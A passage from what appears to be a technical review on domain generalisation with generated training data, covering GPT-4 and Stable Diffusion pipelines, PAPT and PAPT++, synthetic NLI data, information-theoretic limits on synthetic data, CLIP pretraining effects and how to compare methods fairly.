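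$$\sup_f\,|R_{\mu'}(f)-R_\mu(f)|\le\varepsilon$$

With $\delta=0.05$, increasing the number of domains from 3 to 1,000 shrinks the term that depends only on that number from 2.35 to 0.13. Adding domains does not shrink $\varepsilon$, so if $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, the bound cannot fall below 0.3, although Li, Ren and colleagues argue that enough domains will make up for $\varepsilon$.

They assume that $\varepsilon$ is small, but this is hard to satisfy because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the largest gap over every model in the class. Suppose one network in the class recognises generated images by their artefacts, classifies those correctly and gets every real image wrong. Its loss is 0 under $\mu'$ and 1 under $\mu$, so $\varepsilon=1$ and the bound is vacuous. Deep networks are flexible enough that the class could realistically contain such a network. Training may never select it, but it still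 counts towards $\varepsilon$.

The theorem also assumes independent draws from $\mu'$, but the settings in a single list from GPT-4 depend on each other. It covers training on generated images alone, while the main experiments mix them with real ones. The bound therefore explains why a good substitute would help, but whether GPT-4 is a good substitute can only be tested experimentally.

### Training with several, one or no real domains

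The table shows accuracy on unseen domains for a ResNet-50 trained with ERM and weight averaging.

| Training data | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several real domains | 78.8% | 87.8% | 70.5% | 46.0% |
| Several real domains and generated images | 80.2% | 90.3% | 74.6% | 47.5% |
| One real domain | 64.2% | 67.9% | 58.2% | not tested |
| One real domain and generated images | 78.0% | 87.6% | 69.4% | not tested |
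| Generated images only | 79.9% | 86.9% | 67.4% | 30.3% |

With several real domains, the generated images raised the four-dataset average from 70.8% to 73.2% with weight averaging and from 67.5% to 70.4% without it. The lead over competing methods is smaller than it appears from the paper's averages. The paper lists 66.9% for SWAD and 65.9% for MIRO, which keeps features close to those of a pretrained model, but their scores on these four datasets average 71.1% and 69.8%. The lower figures probably include a fifth dataset, TerraIncognita. On the four datasets, the lead over SWAD is therefore about two points instead of six.

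The gain was smaller for a stronger backbone. Generated images raised the average accuracy of a fine-tuned CLIP model from 80.6% to 81.8%. On PACS, fine-tuning on real images alone had reduced CLIP's accuracy from 96.2% to 95.3%, and adding the generated images raised it to 96.5%.

Adding generated images helped most when training used a single real domain. Average accuracy over three datasets rose from 58.4% to 75.0% with plain ERM, and from 63.4% to 78.3% with weight averaging. The latter is close to the 79.0% from training on several real domains without generated images. However, generated images alone averaged 78.1% with weight averaging, so the real domain added only about 0.3 points there, compared with about two points with plain ERM.

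Li, Ren and colleagues train a model without any collected images, which they call data-free domain generalisation. The user supplies only the classes and their definitions, and the model is tested on every real domain. Compared with ordinary training, the results were close on VLCS and PACS, three points lower on OfficeHome and nearly 16 points lower on DomainNet. DomainNet has 345 classes, and its quickdraw domain consists of rough doodles, which images of plausible, photo-realistic settings are unlikely to resemble.

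A user in this position could also skip the generated images and classify with CLIP directly, by checking which class name best matches each image. *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) reports that this method, using CLIP's version of ResNet-50, scored 76.0% on VLCS, 90.6% on PACS, 68.6% on OfficeHome and 45.6% on DomainNet. It beat the network trained on generated images on every dataset except VLCS. Generating images is still useful for someone who needs a classifier without CLIP's pretraining, but on most of these datasets it is not the best use of the available models.

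Chen and colleagues' method, DoP, improves CLIP without generating any images. It learns made-up style words that CLIP's text encoder represents differently from one another. For each test image, it picks the closest style and adjusts it to make CLIP's predictions on several altered copies of the image more confident. With a larger backbone, DoP raised average accuracy over the four datasets from 79.6% to 82.0%. PromptStyler, which also learns style words but does not adapt to the test image, reached 80.8%. The learned styles did not help by themselves, as DoP's accuracy without the adjustment was only 75.8%. DoP therefore relies on unlabelled target data, which ordinary domain generalisation does not allow.

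### How much the named domains contribute

Generated images could help just by adding training data, so Li, Ren and colleagues compared several ways of making them. All versions below use weight averaging and several real domains.

| Training | VLCS | PACS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 78.8% | 87.8% | 83.3% |
| MixStyle | 78.7% | 87.7% | 83.2% |
| DSU | 77.7% | 87.6% | 82.7% |
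| AutoAugment | 78.6% | 88.6% | 83.6% |
| Images from class names | 79.3% | 88.0% | 83.7% |
| Images from GPT-4 prompts, no new domain named | 79.3% | 88.5% | 83.9% |
| Images from named new domains | 80.2% | 90.3% | 85.3% |

Asking for new domains accounts for 1.4 points of the two-point gain, or about 70%. Images of the classes with no domain named account for 0.4 points, and better prompts for the other 0.2. Larger batches, which the extra images require, did not help by themselves. MixStyle and DSU did not improve on the baseline either, so blending was not a substitute for the new images in this test.

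The comparison still doesn't separate the effect of new domains from that of greater variety within each class. A list of settings changes the background, the lighting and often the pose of the object, any of which might help. The scaling results do rule out the number of images as the explanation. Accuracy kept rising when the researchers added more domains with 64 images each, but it levelled off and then fell when they added the same number of images without naming new domains.

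The choice of language model also matters. On PACS, where the baseline was 87.8%, settings from GPT-4 gave 90.3%, Llama-70B 89.3%, Mixtral-8x7B 89.2% and Llama-13B 88.7%. Llama-13B's settings did barely better than GPT-4 prompts that named no new domain, which gave 88.5%. The GPT-4 result may be slightly high by chance, since accuracy averaged 89.9% when the researchers repeated the language-model step three times, and 89.7% when they repeated the image generation.

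The method also depends on what the image generator can draw. Li, Ren and colleagues acknowledge that current generators do poorly in specialised fields such as medical imaging, where varied real data is especially hard to collect. GPT-4 could describe an unfamiliar scanner, but the description wouldn't help if the generator drew an unrealistic scan. The researchers also warn that both models tend to produce common versions of an object, so rare ones may remain underrepresented.

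### Learning styles that are hard to put into words

A written list cannot easily describe every style. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* replaces the words with trainable embeddings inside Stable Diffusion. Its method, PAPT, first learns an embedding for each class from the source images. It then learns styles one at a time, each as an embedding that fills the [style] slot in "a photo of a [class] in the style of [style]". A memory bank starts with a few hand-chosen styles, such as watercolour and oil painting, and stores each new one.

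To train a new style, PAPT minimises

$$L_{\text{class}}+\lambda L_{\text{domain}},\qquad L_{\text{domain}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i$$

The first term is low when the image still matches its class. In the second term, $p_i$ is the estimated probability that the image belongs to stored style $i$, and the $p_i$ sum to one. The aim is to make the new style unlike all the stored ones.

The formula does not quite do this, because minimising its second term favours an image that copies one stored style over an image that resembles none. For an image equally unlike three stored styles, each style has a probability of 1/3 and the term is −3.3. For an image that clearly matches one of them, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the term is −9.2. Accuracy still rose as PAPT added styles, so the implementation may differ from the formula, or the variety may come from elsewhere in the process.

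PAPT searches for new styles, whether or not they are useful to the classifier. *PAPT++* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for images that the current classifier gets wrong. It resembles the adversarial method of Volpi and colleagues, but adjusts an image generator instead of editing the source images.

PAPT++ first fine-tunes a small set of added weights in Stable Diffusion so that its images match their class names and differ from one another. It draws 32 reference images per class with this generator. Then it repeats two steps for eight rounds. In the first step, it holds the classifier fixed and trains the generator to minimise

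$$L_{\text{den}}-\lambda_{\text{risk}}L_{\text{risk}}$$

$L_{\text{risk}}$ is the classifier's loss on newly generated images, so the generator learns to make images that are hard to classify. $L_{\text{den}}$ measures how well the generator can still remove noise from the reference images, which discourages it from making images that no longer belong to the class. In the second step, the classifier trains on the source images and 16 new images per class.

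The table compares both methods with blending when only one real domain is available. PACS and VLCS use ResNet-18, while OfficeHome uses ResNet-50.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.3% | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| MixStyle | 52.5% | 59.6% | 39.0% |
| DSU | 59.0% | 62.8% | not reported |
| PAPT | 72.7% | 73.4% | 62.0% |
| PAPT++ | 73.4% | 74.2% | 65.4% |

Generated images help most when the source is far from ordinary photos. With sketches as the source, PAPT scored 80.3% on the other PACS domains, while DSU scored 47.8%. With paintings as the source, DSU scored 71.5% and PAPT 69.8%. With the VOC2007 photos in VLCS as the source, PAPT scored 73.2%, below both ERM and MixStyle.

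PAPT's learned styles account for less of the gain than the overall scores suggest. The next table adds its components one at a time.

| Training data | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|
| One real domain | 46.6% | 62.0% |
| Images from class names added | 58.8% | 68.3% |
| Learned class embeddings and hand-chosen styles | 66.3% | 69.1% |
| One learned style added | 70.2% | 72.5% |
| Further learned styles added | 72.7% | 73.4% |

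About half of the gain on each dataset came from images generated with only the class name, using the prompt "a photo of a [class]". These images raised the accuracy of a model trained on sketches from 27.5% to 66.9%, in a test where photos are one of the three target domains. Learned styles contributed 6.4 of the 26.1 points gained on PACS and 4.3 of the 11.4 on VLCS.

### Do difficult images help?

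In PAPT++, the source images affect the generator only through the classifier's loss, which steers generation towards images the classifier handles poorly. Removing this influence by setting $\lambda_{\text{risk}}=0$ lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points on PACS and 2.0 on VLCS, while the full method gained 26.8 and 12.3 points over training on the real domain alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from images that Stable Diffusion could generate without any information about the source domain.

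Making images harder to classify also made their labels less reliable. Xu, Cheng and colleagues used CLIP to check whether the PACS images still showed the right class. Without a search for difficult images, 93.1% passed, compared with 87.5% for the full method and only 61.8% when they removed the term that keeps the generator close to its reference images. Neither difficulty nor variety alone was enough to make the images useful for training. The set made without that term was the hardest for a separate classifier, but training on it gave 70.7% accuracy, compared with 73.4% for the full method. The reference images alone were the most varied by one measure, but gave only 67.5%.

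The paper also proves a bound on the target loss. For each class $k$, let $B_k$ be the set of image distributions that the generator can produce while staying close to its references, and let $\pi_k$ be the share of target images in that class. Then

$$R_T(f)\le\sum_k\pi_k\max_{P\in B_k}R_k(f;P)+L_{\max}\sum_k\pi_k\rho_k$$

The first sum is the worst loss on distributions in these sets. The second is a penalty for target images that the sets do not cover, where $L_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss and $\rho_k$ is the distance from the target's images of class $k$ to the nearest distribution in $B_k$. This distance ranges from 0, if the generator can reproduce the target distribution exactly, to 1. Like the distance from the hull in the earlier bound, $\rho_k$ makes the guarantee uninformative when it is large and cannot be measured without target data. Two further terms account for an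 imperfect search and a limited number of images.

With several real domains, PAPT++ can be compared to methods that use generators for blending. It scored 81.5% on VLCS, 1.7 points above Noori and colleagues' FDS and 2.6 above Hemati and colleagues' method. On OfficeHome it scored 72.4%, 1.3 and 4.2 points above the same two methods. MixStyle scored 77.9% on VLCS and 60.4% on OfficeHome. All three generator methods use early versions of Stable Diffusion, so a larger generator does not explain the lead. But the blending results come from the original papers, and differences in training may account for part of a gap of one or two points.

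PAPT++ also did well when trained on clean CIFAR-10 photos and tested on noisy, blurred and otherwise damaged ones. It averaged 82.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for ERM and 74.1% for PAPT. The results varied by two to three points between runs.

### Changing features with text

A method can also use descriptions of new domains without generating any images. *Prototype-Anchored Generalized Manifold Regression for Unknown-Domain Object Detection* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on daytime driving scenes in clear weather and tests it at night, in rain and in fog. Detection is harder than classification because the model must find every object as well as name it.

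The method, MR-DCoT, builds each description in stages. A captioning model extracts keywords from the source images, and GPT lists groups of words for conditions that might change, such as weather or lighting. GPT then turns one group into a phrase, such as "driving down the road on a rainy night", and expands the phrase into a detailed sentence. CLIP encodes the output of each stage, and the method adds the encodings.

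A small network converts the result into a new mean and standard deviation for each feature channel. These replace the original style statistics, as in MixStyle, but come from the text instead of two training images. They can lie outside the affine span of the training images because CLIP learned about rain and darkness from other data. The operation can only rescale and shift each channel, so a second process imitates blurred edges and lost detail by repeatedly blurring the features and partly restoring them with guidance from the text. Finally, the detector learns to move the altered features back towards the original ones and towards a typical example of the same class.

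The table gives the mean average precision, a detection score that falls with both missed objects and false alarms. All four detectors use the same backbone.

| Training | Clear night | Rain at dusk | Rain at night | Daytime fog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 34.4% | 26.0% | 12.4% | 32.0% | 26.2% |
| DIV (random style changes) | 42.5% | 38.1% | 24.1% | 37.2% | 35.5% |
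| SE-COT (staged text only) | 42.0% | 39.2% | 24.5% | 40.6% | 36.6% |
| MR-DCoT | 47.4% | 42.2% | 28.1% | 42.8% | 40.1% |

Text guidance scored 1.1 points higher on average than random style changes, and most of that gain came from fog. Random changes did slightly better on clear nights. The blurring and the correction of altered features together added 3.5 points. These results suggest that describing the new domain helps, but that random variation gives most of the same improvement over an ordinary detector.

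MR-DCoT also worked when the domain changed from photos to art. It scored 43.1% on clip art, compared with 26.5% for the ordinary detector, and 37.3% on comics, compared with 19.4%.

### New domains of written text

For language tasks, the same model can name the domains and write the examples. Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models* for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another or contradicts it. For example, "You can shop there at eight in the evening" contradicts "The shop closes at six".

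The researchers gave a language model 18 sample texts from eight domains, including news and product reviews, and had it produce new domain names with matching texts. The output favoured certain kinds of forum, so they picked 38 varied domains by hand, including song lyrics, legal documents and children's stories. The model then wrote equal numbers of short and long texts for each domain. A second, larger model wrote a statement about each text and labelled the statement as following from the text, contradicting it or neither. The researchers had tuned this second model on MNLI, a dataset with five kinds of text in its training set.

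The result was 684,929 examples, some with wrong labels. Three authors checked 500 examples, and at least two agreed on a label for 490. The generated label matched theirs in 80% of those cases, and in 90% of the cases where all three agreed.

They then trained models of three sizes and tested them on 11 unfamiliar datasets. The task was to detect whether a summary, reply or claim was consistent with its source. The scores below measure how well a model ranks consistent texts above inconsistent ones, and guessing would give 50%.

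| Training data | 60 million parameters | 770 million | 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 63.5% | 77.8% | 82.8% |
| Three existing datasets pooled | 65.3% | 82.2% | 85.7% |
| Generated data | 72.1% | 84.7% | 85.8% |

Pooling the existing datasets is the closest equivalent here to training on a mixture of source domains, and the pool was about as large as the generated set. The smallest model scored 6.7 points higher when trained on the generated data than on the pool, but for the largest model the difference was less than 0.1. New domains may help a large model less because its pretraining already covered many kinds of text. A sample of the generated data cut to MNLI's size did about as well as the full set, so quantity doesn't explain the advantage over MNLI.

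Training on varied generated data worked less well than training on data from the right distribution. On ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult examples, the largest model scored 73.4% after training on ANLI and 57.9% after training on the generated data. Another synthetic dataset, made specifically for checking consistency, also gave better results than the generated data on the 11 test sets, with 88.1% against 85.8%.

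The advantage may also come partly from the skill of the models that wrote the examples. When Hosseini and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model to write the statements, it often copied part of the text or simply negated it, and the examples were of little use for training.

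## How new the generated domains are

A generated domain can be absent from a classifier's source domains but present in the training data of the image generator or the classifier's pretrained backbone. When Stable Diffusion generates a dog in a cityscape for a PACS classifier, the image may lie outside the hull of the source domains. But Stable Diffusion's training images included many dogs and many cities, as did CLIP's, which matters if the classifier uses CLIP as its backbone. The image may still be useful, but it transfers knowledge from Stable Diffusion's training data instead of extrapolating from the source domains.

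### The data-processing argument

Information theory limits what a generator can add. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, derive the limit in a few lines. Let $X$ be the facts that matter for the task, such as how each class looks in every style. Let $D$ be the training data and $Z$ the trained model. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. One can split the information that $D$ and $Z$ jointly hold about $X$ in two ways:

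$$I(X;Z)+I(X;D\mid Z)=I(X;D)+I(X;Z\mid D)$$

If training uses nothing but $D$ and random numbers, then $Z$ reveals nothing about $X$ to someone who already has $D$, so the last term is zero. Information is never negative, which leaves the data processing inequality:

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;D)$$

Extra processing steps do not raise the limit, even if they include training a generator on $D$, sampling a million images and training a classifier on them. In the earlier example, two worlds agree on every source image but give opposite labels to the target. If both worlds are equally likely, identifying the real one takes one bit of information. The source data contain none of that information, so nothing computed from them can contain any.

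The limit rises if the process uses an outside signal $S$:

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;D)+I(X;S\mid D)$$

When a language model describes new domains and Stable Diffusion generates images of them, $S$ includes the knowledge in both models and in the CLIP filter. A filter that accepts or rejects 1,000 images adds at most 1,000 bits. $S$ also includes the knowledge behind human choices. DSU's random noise carries no information about the target, but the decision to randomise style and keep the label carries some, because it relies on knowing that style rarely determines the class.

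*Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar limit for Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. For example, the average of 50 measurements with a standard deviation of 1 has a standard error of about 0.14. Drawing 10,000 synthetic measurements from a Gaussian centred on that average leaves the error at about 0.14, because every synthetic measurement includes the error of the original average. Calculating the error as if the synthetic measurements were real would give 0.01, which is too low.

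Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object that these limits assume a learner with unlimited computing power. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing only against itself. The rules of chess already determine the best moves, so by the standard measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues instead measure the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. In one experiment, they trained language models to predict the state of a row of cells after 48 steps of one of three simple rules. The models learned the first rule's patterns almost at once, could not predict the second's output, and slowly learned the third's complex patterns. All three outputs took the same amount of computation to generate, but the models learned much only from the third.

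A generator can therefore help a classifier by making existing information easier to learn. This could help when the target follows from the sources in a complicated way, as good chess moves follow from the rules. It does not help when the sources don't determine the answer, as in the two worlds. Finzi and colleagues caution that their measure doesn't guarantee success on any particular new task.

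Even a generator with plenty of outside knowledge may not cover the target. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, prove that the usual guarantees still hold if the generated images cover the real distribution and no part of that distribution is too rare among them. If the generator misses a region, a flexible classifier can be almost perfect on generated images and almost always wrong in that region, and no test on generated data can detect this. A guarantee is still possible if the classifier's output and the true label probabilities change only gradually from image to image, but it depends on how many real images are too far from every generated one.

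The previous section described a hypothetical network that classifies generated images correctly and real ones wrongly. Odunlami and colleagues built one, using 32,200 images from four current generators. Its error was 99.25% on real images and at most 0.5% on generated ones. Ordinary training did not produce such a network; across a varied set of normally trained networks, lower error on generated images tended to go with lower error on real ones.

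### Generated images and the photos behind them

If a generator learns what it knows from its training images, one could train the classifier on those images directly. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) compared this with training on generated images. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion captioned web images. For each class in a task, they built one set by generating images from captions written by a language model, and another by searching LAION-2B for matching images. They removed copies of test images from the search results, and in both sets they kept the 30% of images with the highest CLIP similarity to the class name.

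They then fine-tuned a CLIP model on one set or the other. To measure what it had learned, they froze its features and trained a linear classifier on the task's own labelled photos. The table shows the results for recognising aircraft models.

| Images used for fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9% |
| 139,000 generated | 68.7% |
| 250,000 generated | 70.7% |
| 500,000 generated | about 72% |
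| 15,000 retrieved | about 72% |
| 139,000 retrieved | 82.7% |

With equal numbers of images, retrieval gained 17.8 points and generation gained 3.8. Matching 15,000 retrieved images took about 33 times as many generated ones. Adding generated images to the full retrieved set made the results worse. On the other four tasks (general photos, textures, cars and flowers), retrieved images always did at least as well as the same number of generated images, and the generated images sometimes reduced accuracy.

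Some of the generated aircraft were wrong in ways that matter for the label. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but the generated ones often had their engines arranged differently. To separate the effect of such mistakes from that of subtler flaws, Geng and colleagues added noise to the retrieved photos and had Stable Diffusion remove it, which preserved the content but introduced the generator's typical artefacts. On aircraft, even slight artefacts reduced accuracy. But photos with fairly strong artefacts still gave higher accuracy than fully generated images, so the wrong content must also have reduced it.

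The retrieved photos were not new to the network either, because this CLIP model was pretrained on LAION-2B. Fine-tuning on them still added 17.8 points, apparently because it focused training on relevant images with useful labels. A gain from generated images is weak evidence that they contain anything new, since repeating familiar images can produce a larger gain.

This comparison did not involve an unseen domain, and Geng and colleagues left robustness to future work. Retrieval also requires access to the generator's training data. At the time, early versions of Stable Diffusion were the only modern text-to-image generators whose data were public.

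### Combinations the generator has never seen

Geng and colleagues suggest that generating images could be better than finding them when the desired combinations are rare or absent in the generator's training data. For example, a generator might draw the first sketch of a giraffe, which no search could find. This would not violate the data processing inequality, because the sketch would combine information in the data about giraffes with information about sketches. But drawing it requires assuming that the two combine in the usual way.

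Geng and colleagues cite research suggesting that generators may be better than classifiers at such combinations, but they did not test this. One could test it directly by removing all sketches of some classes from a generator's training data, having the generator draw sketches of those classes, and training a classifier on the results. The additive decoder described earlier passed a simple version of this test with pictures of two balls, but web images are far less orderly.

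In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models from scratch on photos and selected parts of DomainNet, then tested each one on sketches of the same classes. In the table, "other domains" means clipart, infographics, paintings and quick doodles.

| Training data | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Photos | 19.5% |
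| Photos and other domains | 30.1% |
| The same, with sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| The same, with sketches of objects outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| With sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

The second row is ordinary domain generalisation, where training on the other domains helped a great deal. Surprisingly, in the third row, showing the model some real sketches slightly reduced its accuracy on the rest. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to assign every sketch to one of the classes it had seen as sketches. When they replaced those sketches with sketches of objects that were not possible answers in the test, accuracy rose to 36.9%.

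Adding real sketches of the tested classes improved results by 14 to 16 points, depending on the baseline. This is a rough upper limit on the gain from generated sketches. Generated data can create a similar shortcut if each class has its own backgrounds.

The results are discouraging when the generator's training covered little of the whole field. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise injuries for a robotic rescue system, starting from 362 photos of actors and manikins with simulated wounds. For each of five tasks, they expanded the training set to 2,000 images per class with either AugMix or one of several image generators. Most generators were trained or adapted on the photos, but OpenAI's gpt-image-1.5 relied entirely on its pretraining.

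No generator consistently beat AugMix, which only overlays random transformations of real photos. StyleGAN2 often reproduced its training images, while some methods with more varied output produced impossible anatomy. Other images looked convincing but showed clean, well-lit wounds that were easier to classify than real ones, so they mostly added cases the classifier could already handle. Zhang and colleagues used standard settings instead of fully tuning each generator, and each task had a single small validation set, so they could have missed a modest benefit. But new domains would be most useful in fields like this, where four hours of staging and photography yielded only 8 to 16 usable images.

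### How much web-scale pretraining supplies

A target domain can also be less new than it seems, because the backbone's pretraining data may include similar images. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, asked how well CLIP would recognise drawings and paintings if its training data had contained only natural images. They started from LAION-200M, a version of a public web collection with near-duplicates removed. They labelled 19,000 of its images by hand, then trained classifiers to separate natural images from renditions, their term for drawings, paintings and other images with simplified textures. At least 7.9% of the images in LAION-200M, about 16 million, were renditions.

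They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each and tested them on standard benchmarks with images of the wrong kind removed.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 36.99% | 39.58% |

Replacing under a quarter of the natural images more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a point. This is strong evidence that examples of a missing domain help, at least when there are millions of real ones. The last row shows that an ordinary web sample already provides nearly all of this benefit. The sketches in PACS are therefore not a new kind of image for a model that starts from CLIP, even if its fine-tuning data contain no sketches.

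More natural images did not close the gap. On most rendition tests, models trained only on natural images reached about 0.4 times the accuracy of models trained on equally large web samples, with training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. Natural images still helped somewhat, since models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. The 17.81% may be slightly too high, because the filter for natural images had a precision of 98%, so about a million of the 57 million images may not be natural.

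Near-copies of test images do not explain CLIP's success, because CLIP still did well on drawings when some of the same researchers removed them from the training data in an earlier study. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, so the model had still seen millions of images in the relevant styles.

### Images that pretraining taught well or badly

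Teterwak and colleagues looked at individual test images instead of whole domains. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how closely CLIP's embedding of each image matches its embedding of the text for the correct class, such as "a photo of a dog". Their alignment score is the cosine similarity between the two:

$$\text{alignment}(I,T)=\frac{f_I(I)\cdot f_T(T)}{\lVert f_I(I)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(T)\rVert}$$

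Here $f_I$ and $f_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders. Teterwak and colleagues removed images that scored below 0.15, which often have the wrong label, and those above 0.4, which often contain the class name as text. They split the rest at 0.21 into images learned well in pretraining and images learned badly. The table gives averages over PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet.

| Model | Well learned in pretraining | Poorly learned in pretraining |
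|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| MIRO with averaged weights | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuned on all domains, including the target | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CLIPood, which keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original CLIP, scored 6.3 points below the target-trained model on well-learned images and 18.7 points below it on poorly learned ones. On both sets, ERM did worse than CLIP without fine-tuning, so training on the source domains destroyed some useful knowledge. On the well-learned PACS images, CLIPood corrected 70 of CLIP's mistakes and introduced 179 new ones. On the poorly learned images, it corrected 62 of 160 mistakes and introduced 15 new ones.

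The alignment score partly measures how hard an image is, since the target-trained model also lost 15.2 points on the poorly learned images, which often show small objects in cluttered scenes. It's unsurprising that the score predicts accuracy, because CLIP classifies images by comparing these same similarities across classes. Fine-tuning on several source domains did little to change the pattern, which is more informative.

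Resemblance to the pretraining images predicted accuracy much less well than the alignment score did. Teterwak and colleagues found each test image's nearest neighbour in LAION-400M and split the benchmarks by how similar the two were. Accuracy averaged 76.2% on the more similar images and 69.9% on the less similar ones, a gap of 6.3 points. Splitting by alignment score gave a gap of 24 to 29 points for every method trained on the source domains.

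This need not conflict with the large effect of removing renditions from CLIP's training data, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed a whole domain, while Teterwak and colleagues compared test images for a model whose pretraining already included drawings and paintings. In PACS, the target domains were closer to their nearest pretraining images than to the source domains, and some test images had exact duplicates in LAION. Once a model knows a style, a slightly closer match may add little. A similar image also teaches the model little about the class if its caption is unhelpful.

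Without pretraining, a model learns very little from the source domains. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch averaged 28.0% over the five datasets, compared with 73.6% for a CLIP model fine-tuned with the same method. The two networks have different designs, but that is unlikely to explain most of the 46-point gap.

### Newer generators can give worse training data

Better-looking images are not necessarily better for training. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) compared thirteen openly available generators released between 2022 and 2025. With each generator, they made 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, using only the class name as the prompt. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each generator's images and tested it on real photos. The table shows five of the generators and also gives each classifier's accuracy on new images from its own generator.

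| Source of training images | Released | Accuracy on real photos | Accuracy on the generator's own images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

Real photos gave 73.0%. The decline was not steady, since two generators from 2023 gave only 30.5%, less than Stable Diffusion 3.0. But the overall trend was clear, and it also appeared in models trained to locate objects.

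One possible reason is that the newer generators make images of the same class look much alike, which is probably also why their images are easy to tell apart by class (last column). Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured coverage, the share of real images that have at least one generated image nearby in CLIP's feature space. Accuracy on real photos tended to be higher when coverage was higher. Many of the weaker generators produced tight clusters of images near a few real ones and left the rest uncovered.

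More detailed prompts considerably improved coverage and accuracy, especially for generators that did badly with class names alone. A language model wrote these prompts by describing each real training photo in two or three sentences. In terms of the data-processing argument, the descriptions are an outside signal that carries information from 100,000 real photos, and someone who needs images of an unseen domain doesn't have those photos.

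Descriptions did little to improve fine texture. The gap between real and generated training data was smaller when classifiers saw only depth maps, which keep shapes and remove texture, and larger when they saw only 9-by-9-pixel patches. Part of the damage comes from the generator's image-compression component. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained classifiers on real photos passed through this component, accuracy fell from 73.0% to about 70%. For classifiers that saw only fine detail, it fell from 51.6% to about 37%. The components from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux did almost equal damage, so compression does not explain why newer generators gave worse data.

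Replacing Stable Diffusion with a newer model may therefore not improve the methods in the previous section. The results don't show that a newer model would make them worse, because those methods use more varied prompts than a bare class name and usually add the generated images to real ones. The study also excluded proprietary generators, and its newest model dates from August 2025.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

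In many published comparisons of interpolation and extrapolation, the methods also differ in how much outside knowledge they use. MixStyle blends statistics from the source domains, while a system that uses GPT-4 and Stable Diffusion relies on models that were trained on data from much of the web. If the GPT-4 and Stable Diffusion system scores higher, the reason could be that its images fall outside the hull of the source domains or that it has more information. To separate these explanations, a comparison should produce both kinds of image with the same generator, equally detailed prompts and the same filter. On PACS, for example, Stable Diffusion could blend photos, paintings and cartoons in one condition and generate new settings in the other.

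Repeating the comparison with a generator trained only on the source domains would help. If extrapolation had an advantage only with the web-trained generator, that would suggest the advantage came from outside data. Another condition could use real images retrieved from the generator's training data with the same prompts, leaving out sketches if sketches are the target. Generated images would have to give better results than these retrieved images to show that generation adds something beyond retrieval.

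Researchers should compare methods using equal numbers of images and repeat the comparison at several dataset sizes. In the aircraft experiment, 500,000 generated images appeared as effective as 15,000 retrieved ones, but retrieval was far better with equal numbers of images. In the texture task, generated images helped up to about 110,000, after which accuracy declined. A comparison at one size could therefore favour whichever method works best at that size.

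Both conditions also need the same backbone, preferably one whose pretraining excluded the target domain. The CLIP model trained only on natural images would suit tests on sketches, although its filter may have missed a few renditions. If researchers use an ordinary CLIP model, they can at least report results separately for images it learned well and images it learned badly. Otherwise a high average may mostly reflect the backbone's pretraining.

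Tuning is harder to equalise because generator methods have many extra settings, including prompts, filters and blending weights. Each method should get the same number of trials, and its settings should be chosen using held-out source images. The methods should also change images by the same amount, measured for example by how far each one moves an image's features in a fixed network. Otherwise extrapolation could score higher just because it changes images more.

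An experiment also needs enough runs to detect the effect. The methods that use negative weights often gained about half a point from extrapolation, but results can vary by a point between runs. If the standard deviation $s$ between runs is one point, the difference between two averages of $n$ runs has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. Each condition then needs 32 runs for half a point to equal two standard errors, whereas three to five runs are common in this field.
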